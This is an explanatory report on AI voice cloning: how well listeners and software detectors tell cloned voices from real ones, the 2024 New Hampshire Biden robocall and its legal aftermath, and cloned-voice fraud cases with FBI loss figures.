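Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested identity and naturalness with the same voices. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers aged 18 to 75 with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using only each person's first two recordings. The test clips averaged 5.4 seconds, and most were single sentences read aloud.

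In the identity study, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person had spoken both. The researchers didn't mention that some voices might be synthetic. They used software to find similar voices for the pairs with two different people, which made the task harder.

| Pair | Median share of "same" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
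| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding people | 11.1% |

Listeners usually judged a real clip and its clone to be the same speaker, but less reliably than they did two real clips from one person. About 59 per cent of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, and 27 per cent did so for every pair of a real clip and its clone.

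In the naturalness study, another 300 people heard one clip at a time and classified it as real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4 per cent of the real voices and 60.8 per cent of the clones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Half of the clips were clones, and listeners mistook 32.6 per cent of the real voices for AI, so when they called a clip AI-generated they were right about 65 per cent of the time (60.8 / (60.8 + 32.6) = 0.65).

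Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57 per cent for scripted clips and 77 per cent for unscripted ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. They advise against relying on background noise, which many listeners mentioned as a clue but which had no significant effect on accuracy. Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops detection methods, and so has a commercial interest in the finding that people can't tell cloned voices from real ones unaided.

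### Why VIPBench listeners heard two people more often

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, report what looks like a much worse result for voice cloning. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on 9,800 pairs of clips, based on the voices of 100 American public figures. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners thought they heard two people 41 per cent of the time. This figure comes from 400 pairs and about 4,000 judgments, because most of the collection consists of blends of two voices.

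| Pair | Share of "same" answers |
|---|---|
| Two segments of one recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two speakers | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of another speaker | 27% |

Listeners also heard two people in 31 per cent of responses to two real recordings of one speaker, so cloning added only about ten points. They heard one person in 69 per cent of responses to those real pairs, 59 per cent when one recording was a clone, and 26 per cent when the speakers were different. The clones therefore scored about 77 per cent of the way from the different-speaker figure to the same-speaker figure, since (59 − 26) / (69 − 26) = 0.77. The same calculation for Barrington and colleagues gives (83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 0.81. The comparison is rough, because Barrington and colleagues report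 medians across listeners and Tang and Groh report shares of all responses, but it suggests that the two tests differed more in difficulty than in the quality of the clones.

Much of the extra difficulty probably came from how Tang and Groh paired the clips. The speakers in the earlier study recorded all their clips through the same web application. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood can all change. Their listeners answered "same" 91 per cent of the time when both clips came from one recording, but 69 per cent of the time when the clips came from two. The same problem affected the clones, because Tang and Groh made each clone from one recording and compared it with another. As with VALL-E, a clone may copy the room and mood of its sample along with the voice.

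Barrington and colleagues removed everyone who failed an attention check, whereas Tang and Groh excluded nobody, and their ten most active listeners supplied 30 per cent of the judgments. Some inattention would explain why listeners thought they heard two people in nearly 10 per cent of responses to segments of a single recording.

Listeners' familiarity with the speakers explains less than the choice of public figures suggests. After each pair, listeners tried to pick the first speaker's name from a list of four. In 78 per cent of cases they chose wrongly or said they didn't know, and some of the correct answers must have been guesses. Most listeners in both studies were therefore comparing strangers' voices. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people who know a speaker are less likely to mistake that speaker for two different people. A relative might therefore accept a clone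 more readily, or might notice flaws that a stranger would miss.

The cloning system may also have mattered, since Tang and Groh used Cartesia's Sonic 3 instead of ElevenLabs, and neither study compared the two. Tang and Groh also ran a test with CosyVoice 2, but it covered only ten speakers.

The effect of the question's wording is harder to assess. Barrington and colleagues told listeners to focus only on who was talking and ignore how they talked. Tang and Groh asked, "Are these two clips from the same speaker?" A listener who suspected that one clip was synthetic could reasonably answer "different", because a computer isn't the same speaker. Neither study varied the question to measure this.

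VIPBench is also relevant to the speaker similarity scores that developers report. Tang and Groh used pairs of real recordings to work out how similarity scores from eleven speech models relate to listeners' answers, then applied the result to synthetic voices. For every model, listeners answered "same" less often for high-scoring synthetic pairs than expected from the real pairs. A clone that scores 0.75 against a recording of a person therefore seems to sound less like that person than a real recording of them with the same score. This is another reason to doubt that systems that outscore real recordings on Seed-TTS-Eval sound more like the speaker than those recordings do.

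### How human a clone sounds

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested only naturalness, and their listeners did worse than those of Barrington and colleagues. They used recordings of 40 people and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech. Fifty listeners labelled 62 per cent of the real voices and 58 per cent of the clones as human.

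A listener who calls nearly everything human will be right about most real voices without being able to tell them from clones. Researchers separate this bias from actual ability with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means listeners can't tell the two kinds of voice apart. Lavan and colleagues' averages give a d′ of 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10, and Barrington and colleagues' averages give 0.451 − (−0.274), or about 0.7.

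Editing could explain much of this gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, real and synthetic, and regenerated any clones that had audible faults. In the other study, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um". Lavan's listeners had few such clues. A scammer who sends a recorded message can edit it in the same way, but has less opportunity to do so during a live call.

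Lavan and colleagues also tested voices that ElevenLabs created from settings for age, gender and accent, without copying a real person. When listeners heard a mix of all three kinds of voice, they called 72 per cent of the real voices human, 70 per cent of the clones and only 39 per cent of the created voices.

Hearing convincing fakes also seems to make people doubt real voices. Listeners called 81 per cent of the real recordings human when the other half of the clips were created voices, but only 62 per cent of the same recordings when the other half were clones.

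Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, argue that listeners have grown more doubtful of real speech since 2021. In their online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments, with fakes from 138 systems. Accuracy on fakes was little changed from a similar game in 2021, at 71.2 per cent compared with 72.9, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

The drop may have causes other than distrust in daily life. Some of the real recordings came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and may have been harder to judge. Better fakes could also have made players more suspicious during the game, as in Lavan's experiment. The steady accuracy on fakes is also misleading because it averages over old and new methods. Players caught 77 per cent of fakes from flow-matching systems, 66 per cent from systems that generate codec tokens step by step, and 61 per cent from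 commercial services.

Practice helped a little. Players were right 67 per cent of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 were right 71 per cent of the time. The game showed them the correct answer after every clip, but people don't get that feedback on a phone call. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) likewise concludes that unaided listeners are unreliable.

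### How detectors learn and how researchers score them

Software detectors have two parts, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A feature extractor turns the recording into numbers, using either fixed formulas or a neural network already trained on large amounts of human speech. A classifier then combines them into a score. Developers train the detector on recordings labelled as real or fake, so that it scores the two differently.

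A detector can learn any difference between the real and fake recordings it is trained on, including an accidental one. In the 2019 and 2021 editions of ASVspoof, a widely used series of test collections, the real clips tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. A detector could score well partly by measuring these silences, but it would then fail on fakes with longer silences at each end.

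Detectors also become too specific to the generators in their training data. Some fail on a familiar generator after its developer retrains it or changes the random starting values. One remedy is to train the detector to draw a tight boundary around real speech and treat everything outside it as suspect. The detector then depends less on known fakes, but an unusual real recording can also fall outside the boundary.

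Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the software flags speech as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. The figures below are for an imaginary detector whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Real recordings flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 15% | 1% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error have equal rates, which is 5 per cent here. It is 50 per cent for guessing and zero for a perfect detector. Another common measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real recording. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

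The equal error rate (EER) makes a detector look better than it would in use, because evaluators find the threshold after seeing the test results. *SENTRY* (2026) goes further and reports accuracy for each speech generator at that generator's own best-balanced threshold. This shows how separable the recordings are, but in use, a detector's operator has to choose one threshold in advance and apply it to every call.

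### New generators, unfamiliar recordings and phone lines

Detectors' laboratory results have long been a poor guide to their performance elsewhere. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) introduced In-the-Wild, a collection that includes fakes that had circulated in public. The detectors' equal error rates (EERs) on this collection were about three to eleven times as high as on ASVspoof 2019. The best detector's EER stayed at about 33 per cent even after training on more ASVspoof recordings.

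Newer detectors make few errors on either collection. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an EER of 1.20 per cent on In-the-Wild for a detector built on a large speech model. But a detector that does well on one collection of wild recordings can do badly on another test. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) reports that a detector called MoLEx had an EER of 0.03 per cent on In-the-Wild and 31.94 per cent on a set from a 2022 detection challenge. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024, and found that their AUC was on average 48 per cent lower than on the academic collections for which their developers had reported results.

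The 2026 AT-ADD challenge tested detectors on generators absent from their training data, including F5-TTS, CosyVoice 3 and IndexTTS2. The real speech included recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores the detectors with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to real and fake speech. The best baseline scored 99.7 per cent on the development data, which contained generators seen in training, but 76.7 per cent on the final test. The winning team reached 90.7 per cent.

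The top five entries detected nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average they missed 27 per cent of those made with BigVGAN. BigVGAN is a vocoder, so these clips were presumably real speech that the researchers had converted to spectrograms and back. If so, the wording and delivery were human, and detectors could identify the fakes only by fine traces in the waveform. The entries also missed 13 to 17 per cent of fakes re-recorded from a loudspeaker.

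The detectors made even larger errors on real speech. In the 3D-Speaker collection, the best of the five entries wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the real recordings and the worst flagged 83 per cent. The worst entry was good at catching fakes, but partly because it labelled so much speech fake. Teams could train only on data the organisers provided, so a commercial detector trained on more varied data might do better.

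Phone lines make detection harder because they compress the sound and discard high frequencies. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a simple detector on clean recordings and tested it on versions processed with telephone and other codecs. Its EER rose from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent. The EER of the detector in *SONAR* (2025) rose from about 6 per cent with 16,000 audio values a second to nearly 50 per cent with 4,000, because the detector relied on high-frequency traces. Traditional phone calls fall between these two rates, at 8,000 values a second.

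Many detectors look for the traces that neural codecs leave in synthetic speech, but phone and internet services may adopt the same codecs for ordinary calls. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that a detector trained to associate codec traces with synthetic speech is more likely to flag genuine compressed speech as fake.

### When one call in a thousand is a clone

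Even a detector that keeps its laboratory accuracy on real calls can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that it catches 95 per cent of clones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real calls, and that one call in a thousand is a clone. The rate of one in a thousand is an assumption for illustration. In 100,000 calls, the results would be:

| | Clones | Real calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
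| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The detector raises 5,090 alarms, and only 95 of them are right, or about 1.9 per cent. The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(clone | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

The detector is of some use, because an alarm raises the chance that a call uses a cloned voice from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent. But someone who hung up at every alarm would cut off about 53 genuine callers for each cloned one. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag only about 0.1 per cent of real calls, roughly a fiftieth of the rate in the example.

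Actual false-alarm rates can be higher than 5 per cent. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that a detector entered in a 2026 competition flagged 11.25 per cent of real recordings from a source it hadn't been trained on. At that rate, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms would be right, even if the detector caught every clone.

Detectors are more useful on calls that are already suspicious. If a bank's fraud team checks only calls that seem odd, and one in ten of those is a clone, 68 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the example will be correct. A watermark, which a later section covers, can identify cloned speech more reliably, but only if the company that made the voice generator has added one.

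The same calculation applies to human listeners. If people judged 100,000 such calls with the error rates of Barrington and colleagues' listeners, they would recognise about 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect more than 32,000 real callers.

### A frightened listener on a poor line

*Can You Tell It's AI?*, a small study by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), tested listeners on something closer to a scam call than most studies use. The scripts were openings for four scams, such as a warning about bank fraud, with hesitations written in. Two men and two ready-made synthetic voices read them in calm and urgent versions. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. There were few clips and only two human readers, so the result may reflect those readers more than people in general. Reading out a scripted "um" may have made them sound artificial. The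 synthetic voices also didn't imitate anyone the listeners knew.

Experiments like these can't measure how often a cloned voice would deceive a mother who hears her son crying on the phone. The listeners were safe and gave the voices their full attention. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less attentive in real situations and therefore easier to fool. The mother would also have no second clip to compare, only her memory of her son's voice and the caller's claim to be him. If he sounded strange, she could attribute it to tears or a bad connection, since distress changes real voices too. The phone line would hide some of the clone's flaws and some of the details by which she recognizes her son.

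Other differences could protect her. She has heard him speak for years, whereas most listeners in these studies were judging strangers' voices. Unlike a listener who hears a five-second clip in an experiment, she can also ask something only he would know, or hang up and call his number.

Research on detectors has a similar gap. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most of it has used neutral, read speech, so there is little evidence of how well detectors recognise a cloned voice that is sobbing or shouting.

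## The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a recorded phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The voice dismissed Republican tactics as "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's, and told listeners to save their vote for November. Voting in a primary, though, doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election.

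The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts, payment records and an interview with the man behind it. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) is the fullest account of how the calls were made.

### A script, a voice and a borrowed number

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. He had worked on ballot access in other states for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden for the Democratic nomination. Kramer says that he acted alone and that Phillips's campaign knew nothing about the calls.

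At 8:57 on Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI tools. Carpenter sent back two versions in Biden's voice 76 minutes later. He had made them with software from ElevenLabs, and Pindrop, a voice security company, also traced the audio to ElevenLabs by analysing the recording. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden wasn't on the ballot, so his supporters were campaigning for voters to write in his name. Kramer searched campaign finance filings and picked the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was the treasurer of a group running that campaign. Voice Broadcasting, the company he hired to place the calls, added a final sentence in a different voice, telling people to ring Sullivan's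 number if they wanted no more calls.

The first person rang Sullivan at about 6:17 p.m., two minutes after the robocalls were due to start. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers.

### How many calls

Published figures for the size of the campaign differ because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 25,000 | Calls that Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting to quote for or plan |
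| 9,581 | Calls placed, according to the company whose equipment carried them |
| 5,000 | People Kramer later said he had called |
| 3,000 | Calls that FCC staff checked when calculating his fine |

The figure of 9,581 is the most reliable because it comes from the calling equipment's records rather than from a plan or Kramer's memory. But it doesn't show how many people heard the message. Some calls probably went unanswered, and others reached answering machines, where Kramer had asked for the recording to be left.

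### Tracing the source

Kramer incorrectly told Carpenter that nobody could trace the calls because the number was false. A false number changes only what the recipient sees. Each phone company still knows which company or customer passed the call to it, so investigators can work backwards from one company to the next.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, traced the calls for the FCC and identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry a number of them. Lingo named Life Corporation as its customer, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

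On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. The same day, the New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) sent Life a similar order under state election law and demanded records. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

Phone company records and emails identified the people behind the robocall, so the trace would have worked just as well if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. Analysing the audio helped to identify the software.

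Kramer said he had meant to warn the public about AI. In court he called the scheme "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His conduct at the time fits that explanation poorly. The morning after the calls, he sent Carpenter a news report about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he stayed silent for five weeks. Carpenter also said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails.

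### The FCC's ruling on cloned voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that this covers AI-generated voices. Callers can still use cloned voices, but they generally need the recipient's consent first, as they do for other automated calls. The ruling also gave state attorneys general a clearer basis for suing callers who don't get consent.

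The fake Biden message was also a recording, so it counted as a "prerecorded voice" whether or not a computer had generated it. The ruling matters more for software that generates its replies during the call, because there may be no recording.

### Fines for the carrier and the consultant

The FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo, which settled for $1 million in August 2024 (WBUR, 2024). Lingo also agreed to check more carefully who its customers were and whether they were entitled to use the phone numbers they displayed.

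In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The offence was the use of Sullivan's number, so the law would have applied even if Kramer had read the script in his own voice. The FCC treated the imitation of Biden as evidence of Kramer's intent to deceive and as one reason for a heavier penalty.

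Its usual starting point is $1,000 per call. It doubled this because it considered Kramer's conduct intentional, harmful and egregious, then multiplied by the calls it had checked:

$1,000 × 2 × 3,000 = $6,000,000

At the same rate, all 9,581 calls would have cost him about $19.2 million.

### Acquittal in the criminal trial

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025.

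Kramer didn't deny arranging the calls. Ramer reports that Kramer's lawyers argued that the laws didn't apply. The Democratic National Committee had refused to sanction the early primary, so the defence called it a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in that primary.

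The jurors' reasons aren't known, so the verdict doesn't establish that these arguments were correct in law or that the jury thought the call was genuine or harmless. But the second argument shows a risk in laws that protect only candidates, because a cloned voice can mislead voters even if the person imitated isn't on the ballot.

### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call had sued Kramer and the companies in March 2024. The plaintiffs dropped Lingo from the case a year later. In May 2025 they settled with Voice Broadcasting and Life, which agreed to adopt procedures to prevent similar calls, according to the League.

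Kramer never responded to the suit, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as admitted. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge found him liable under the Voting Rights Act, the law on automated calls and two state election laws. His criminal acquittal didn't prevent this because the civil claims rested on different laws and only had to be shown more likely true than not, rather than proved beyond reasonable doubt.

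The magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $500 under federal law and $2,000 under state law, then tripled the sum to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The awards totaled $22,500. The district judge accepted the recommendation on 21 November 2025. He also barred Kramer nationwide from running deceptive and coercive robocall campaigns that frighten voters or make them reluctant to vote.

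A League official called the decision a "critical precedent" (Insurance Journal, 2025), but it is probably weaker than that because Kramer offered no defence for the court to reject. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a question on which other courts disagree. An earlier ruling in the case may carry more weight, because the court made it after hearing arguments from Voice Broadcasting and Life, which had tried to get the suit dismissed. The court held that such a call could plausibly count as an attempt to intimidate or coerce voters.

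### Whether Kramer has to pay

When the FCC fined Kramer, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay". The agency found Kramer quickly, but it cannot force him to pay, and he has said that he will pay neither the $6 million nor the $22,500.

The Supreme Court clarified the legal force of FCC fines on 4 June 2026, in a case about fines on mobile phone companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department sues and wins, with the option of a jury trial that starts afresh. The department has five years from the date of the fine to sue, so in Kramer's case it has until September 2029. Until then the unpaid fine accrues no interest. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) says the fine is effectively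 unenforceable if the department decides not to sue.

The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued Kramer by early December 2026. It has sued in other cases, and announced a court judgment of nearly $10 million against a man named Rhodes, who had made thousands of calls with false numbers. The $22,500 is already a court judgment, so the three voters can try to enforce it.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, on calls to mobile phones without consent. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, warned on behalf of the National Consumer Law Center that this could spread imitations of well-known voices. An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's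 *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), which cites Reuters. Granting the request would not have made Kramer's scheme legal, since a separate law bans deceptive caller ID.

### Did the call keep anyone from voting?

Neither the FCC nor the federal court measured how many people believed the call or stayed home because of it. They didn't need to, because the laws they applied cover attempts to deceive or intimidate voters, whether or not the attempts succeed. The FCC based its finding that Kramer had caused substantial harm on the deception itself, the risk to public trust and the calls to Sullivan.

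The proceedings contain evidence from only a few people about whether recipients believed the call was from Biden. When Sullivan returned one of the calls that Sunday, a woman said she had received a call from President Biden. But all three voters who sued realised that it wasn't him, and all three voted. People who join a lawsuit about a fake call are hardly typical, so their experience can't show how many others were fooled.

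Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer argued he hadn't suppressed turnout because Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The easy win suggests that the calls didn't change the result, but some voters could still have stayed at home. Quick correction may also have limited any effect. News organisations covered the calls on Monday morning, and the White House confirmed that day that the message was fake, so people had time to hear the correction before they voted on Tuesday.

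A better test would compare turnout among the people on Kramer's list with turnout among similar people he didn't call. Such records exist, since the file he sent to Voice Broadcasting was labelled as a list of people who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. Suppose that 60 per cent of an uncalled group of 9,581 people voted. With a called group of the same size, the standard error of the difference in turnout would be

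√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 9,581) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. A drop of two points, about 190 voters, would probably show up, but a drop of half a point, about 48 voters, would be lost in the noise. The two groups would also have to be alike in other ways, such as age and how regularly they vote.

### The messages from "Marco Rubio"

A later impersonation targeted a few powerful people instead of thousands of voters. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported on a State Department cable about someone posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor had used the messaging app Signal to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, and the cable described the messages as AI-generated. It suggested that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Officials told the Associated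 Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

Both the New Hampshire robocall and the Rubio impersonation combined a cloned voice with a false sender identity. Kramer displayed Sullivan's phone number, and the fake Rubio used a Signal display name that looked like a State Department email address. Neither case provides evidence that a cloned voice changed what its targets did.

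The Rubio messages were probably harder to trace than Kramer's calls, which passed through several phone companies that each had a record of the previous one. A Signal message doesn't leave that chain of records. But the targets could check more easily than a voter at home on a Sunday evening, because a foreign minister's staff can call the State Department and ask whether Rubio sent the message.

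## Cloned voices in fraud: family-emergency and executive calls

In a family-emergency scam, a caller claims that a relative is in trouble and demands money at once. In an executive impersonation, an employee hears what seems to be the boss asking for a payment. Both frauds existed long before voice cloning. They require a believable story, a reason for the victim to hurry and a way to collect the money. A cloned voice makes the story more convincing, but the caller needs a sample of the impersonated person's speech to create it.

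### A fake kidnapping in California

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like her daughter panicking and telling her mother that she loved her, before cutting off the audio.

Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* that the man ordered Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and told her to leave the house immediately. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He finally said her daughter would be released at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she called her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

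The daughter's voice served only to make the kidnapping believable. The man could give the story, the threats and the payment instructions in his own voice. Because he played only a short burst of crying, Del Mastro had little to judge the voice by and no chance to ask her daughter a question. Systems that control emotion separately from the voice can produce this kind of distress from a calm recording of the speaker.

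He may not have used a cloned voice. A mother who had just heard that her daughter was in danger might have mistaken another woman's sobs for her daughter's. According to the headline, the scammers used AI, but the article reports no police finding that they did, only that Martinez police are investigating. Scammers can take voice samples from videos that people post online, but Arshad doesn't say where a sample of the daughter's voice might have come from.

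### The $129 million executive fraud

The US Department of Justice announced the executive case in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Authorities had arrested them in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the United States is seeking their extradition. The department uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI.

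The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million, according to the indictment, as reported in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). No court has tested the charges, which Sheetrit's lawyers deny, according to Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026).

The Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An accounting employee at a company received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The group followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to imitate the executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm, whom the group also impersonated. The "lawyer" told the employee to wire the money, which the group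 converted into cryptocurrency.

Here the cloned voice backed up an email, so an employee who might have doubted the written request seemed to hear it from the boss. The lawyer's voice mattered less, because an employee who had never met the lawyer couldn't notice a poor likeness. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI for the lawyers too, but they also describe a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", that Soall used when playing British lawyers. The script included language meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a summary of the official release.

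Heaton argues that the lawyer helped the fraud more than the imitation of the executive did. The lawyer made the payment look as if professionals had already checked it, and confidentiality gave the employee a reason not to involve the colleague who would normally approve it. Heaton's consultancy has an interest in this conclusion because it sells advice on payment procedures, but the script's emphasis on secrecy supports the argument.

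Few of the targets seem to have paid. The indictment mentions thousands of targeted companies and gives amounts for six victims, who lost $31.9 million in total, or about $5.3 million each. At that average, losses of $129 million would mean about 24 victims, or roughly 1 in 80 if 2,000 companies were targeted. The number of victims would be higher if the others lost less. This estimate does not show how often employees obey a cloned voice, since some targets may have received only the email. But it suggests that this kind of fraud can be very profitable even if nearly every target refuses.

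### What the FBI counted

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime, received 22,364 complaints containing AI-related information, with losses of $893 million (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). These accounted for 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | All complaints | All losses |
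|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 72,984 | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 24,768 | $3,047 million |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 23,159 | $929 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 89,129 | $122 million |
| All complaints to IC3 | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million |

The FBI doesn't say how many of these complaints involve voices. Executive impersonation falls under business email compromise, where scammers may have used AI to write an email rather than clone a voice. The FBI calls family-emergency calls distress scams and places them under confidence and romance scams. It reports more than $5 million in losses from distress scams but doesn't give the number of complaints, and it is unclear from its wording whether the losses include calls made without AI. A false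 ransom demand like the one in Martinez might instead count as extortion.

Investment fraud accounts for 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. In those cases AI often writes messages to the victims or produces fake celebrity endorsements, sometimes with imitated voices. Even if every AI-related business email compromise and every distress scam had involved a cloned voice, losses from the two would come to about $35 million, or 4 per cent of the total.

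Coverage of voice scams often gives the larger figure, $893 million. AARP, an American organisation for older people, mentions cloned voices in "family in distress" calls when it cites this figure. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, opens with a call from a supposed grandchild and quotes the same total, but adds that most of it came from investment scams.

The complaints about executives are few, but the losses are large. Victims lost an average of $224,000 in the 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise, compared with $123,000 in all cases of that crime. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 per cent of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. Arshad cites a Gallup survey that found no difference by age in how often people fall victim to scams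 of all kinds, so the larger losses don't mean that older people are easier to fool.

These figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing, because the FBI didn't record this category in 2023 or 2024. In Britain, Heaton reports from the banking association UK Finance, losses to executive fraud more than doubled to £3.3 million in the first half of 2026. The £3.3 million includes fraud by fake emails as well as fake voices, and was only about 1 per cent of the £316 million that victims were tricked into sending to fraudsters.

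### Knowing whether a voice was cloned

Victims seldom have evidence of what they heard. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who received a call from someone posing as his wife. The caller claimed to have forgotten her wallet and to need a credit card to pay for petrol, but his wife was at home with him and drives an electric car. He thought the voice sounded exactly like hers, apart from an odd rhythm, and guessed that the caller was using a live voice filter because the answers came too quickly for AI. He hadn't recorded the call, so nobody could test his guess.

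A complaint that mentions AI often records the victim's explanation rather than an investigator's finding. Some victims may blame AI for a call made by a human impersonator because they have read about cloned voices, which inflates the count of AI-related complaints. Others may never suspect a good clone, which lowers the count. The sizes of these errors are unknown. Even a recording may not settle whether a voice was cloned, since detectors make more mistakes on phone audio.

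Investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total, but only $632 million of that came from complaints mentioning AI. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap doesn't prove it, because fraudsters can also run investment scams without AI.

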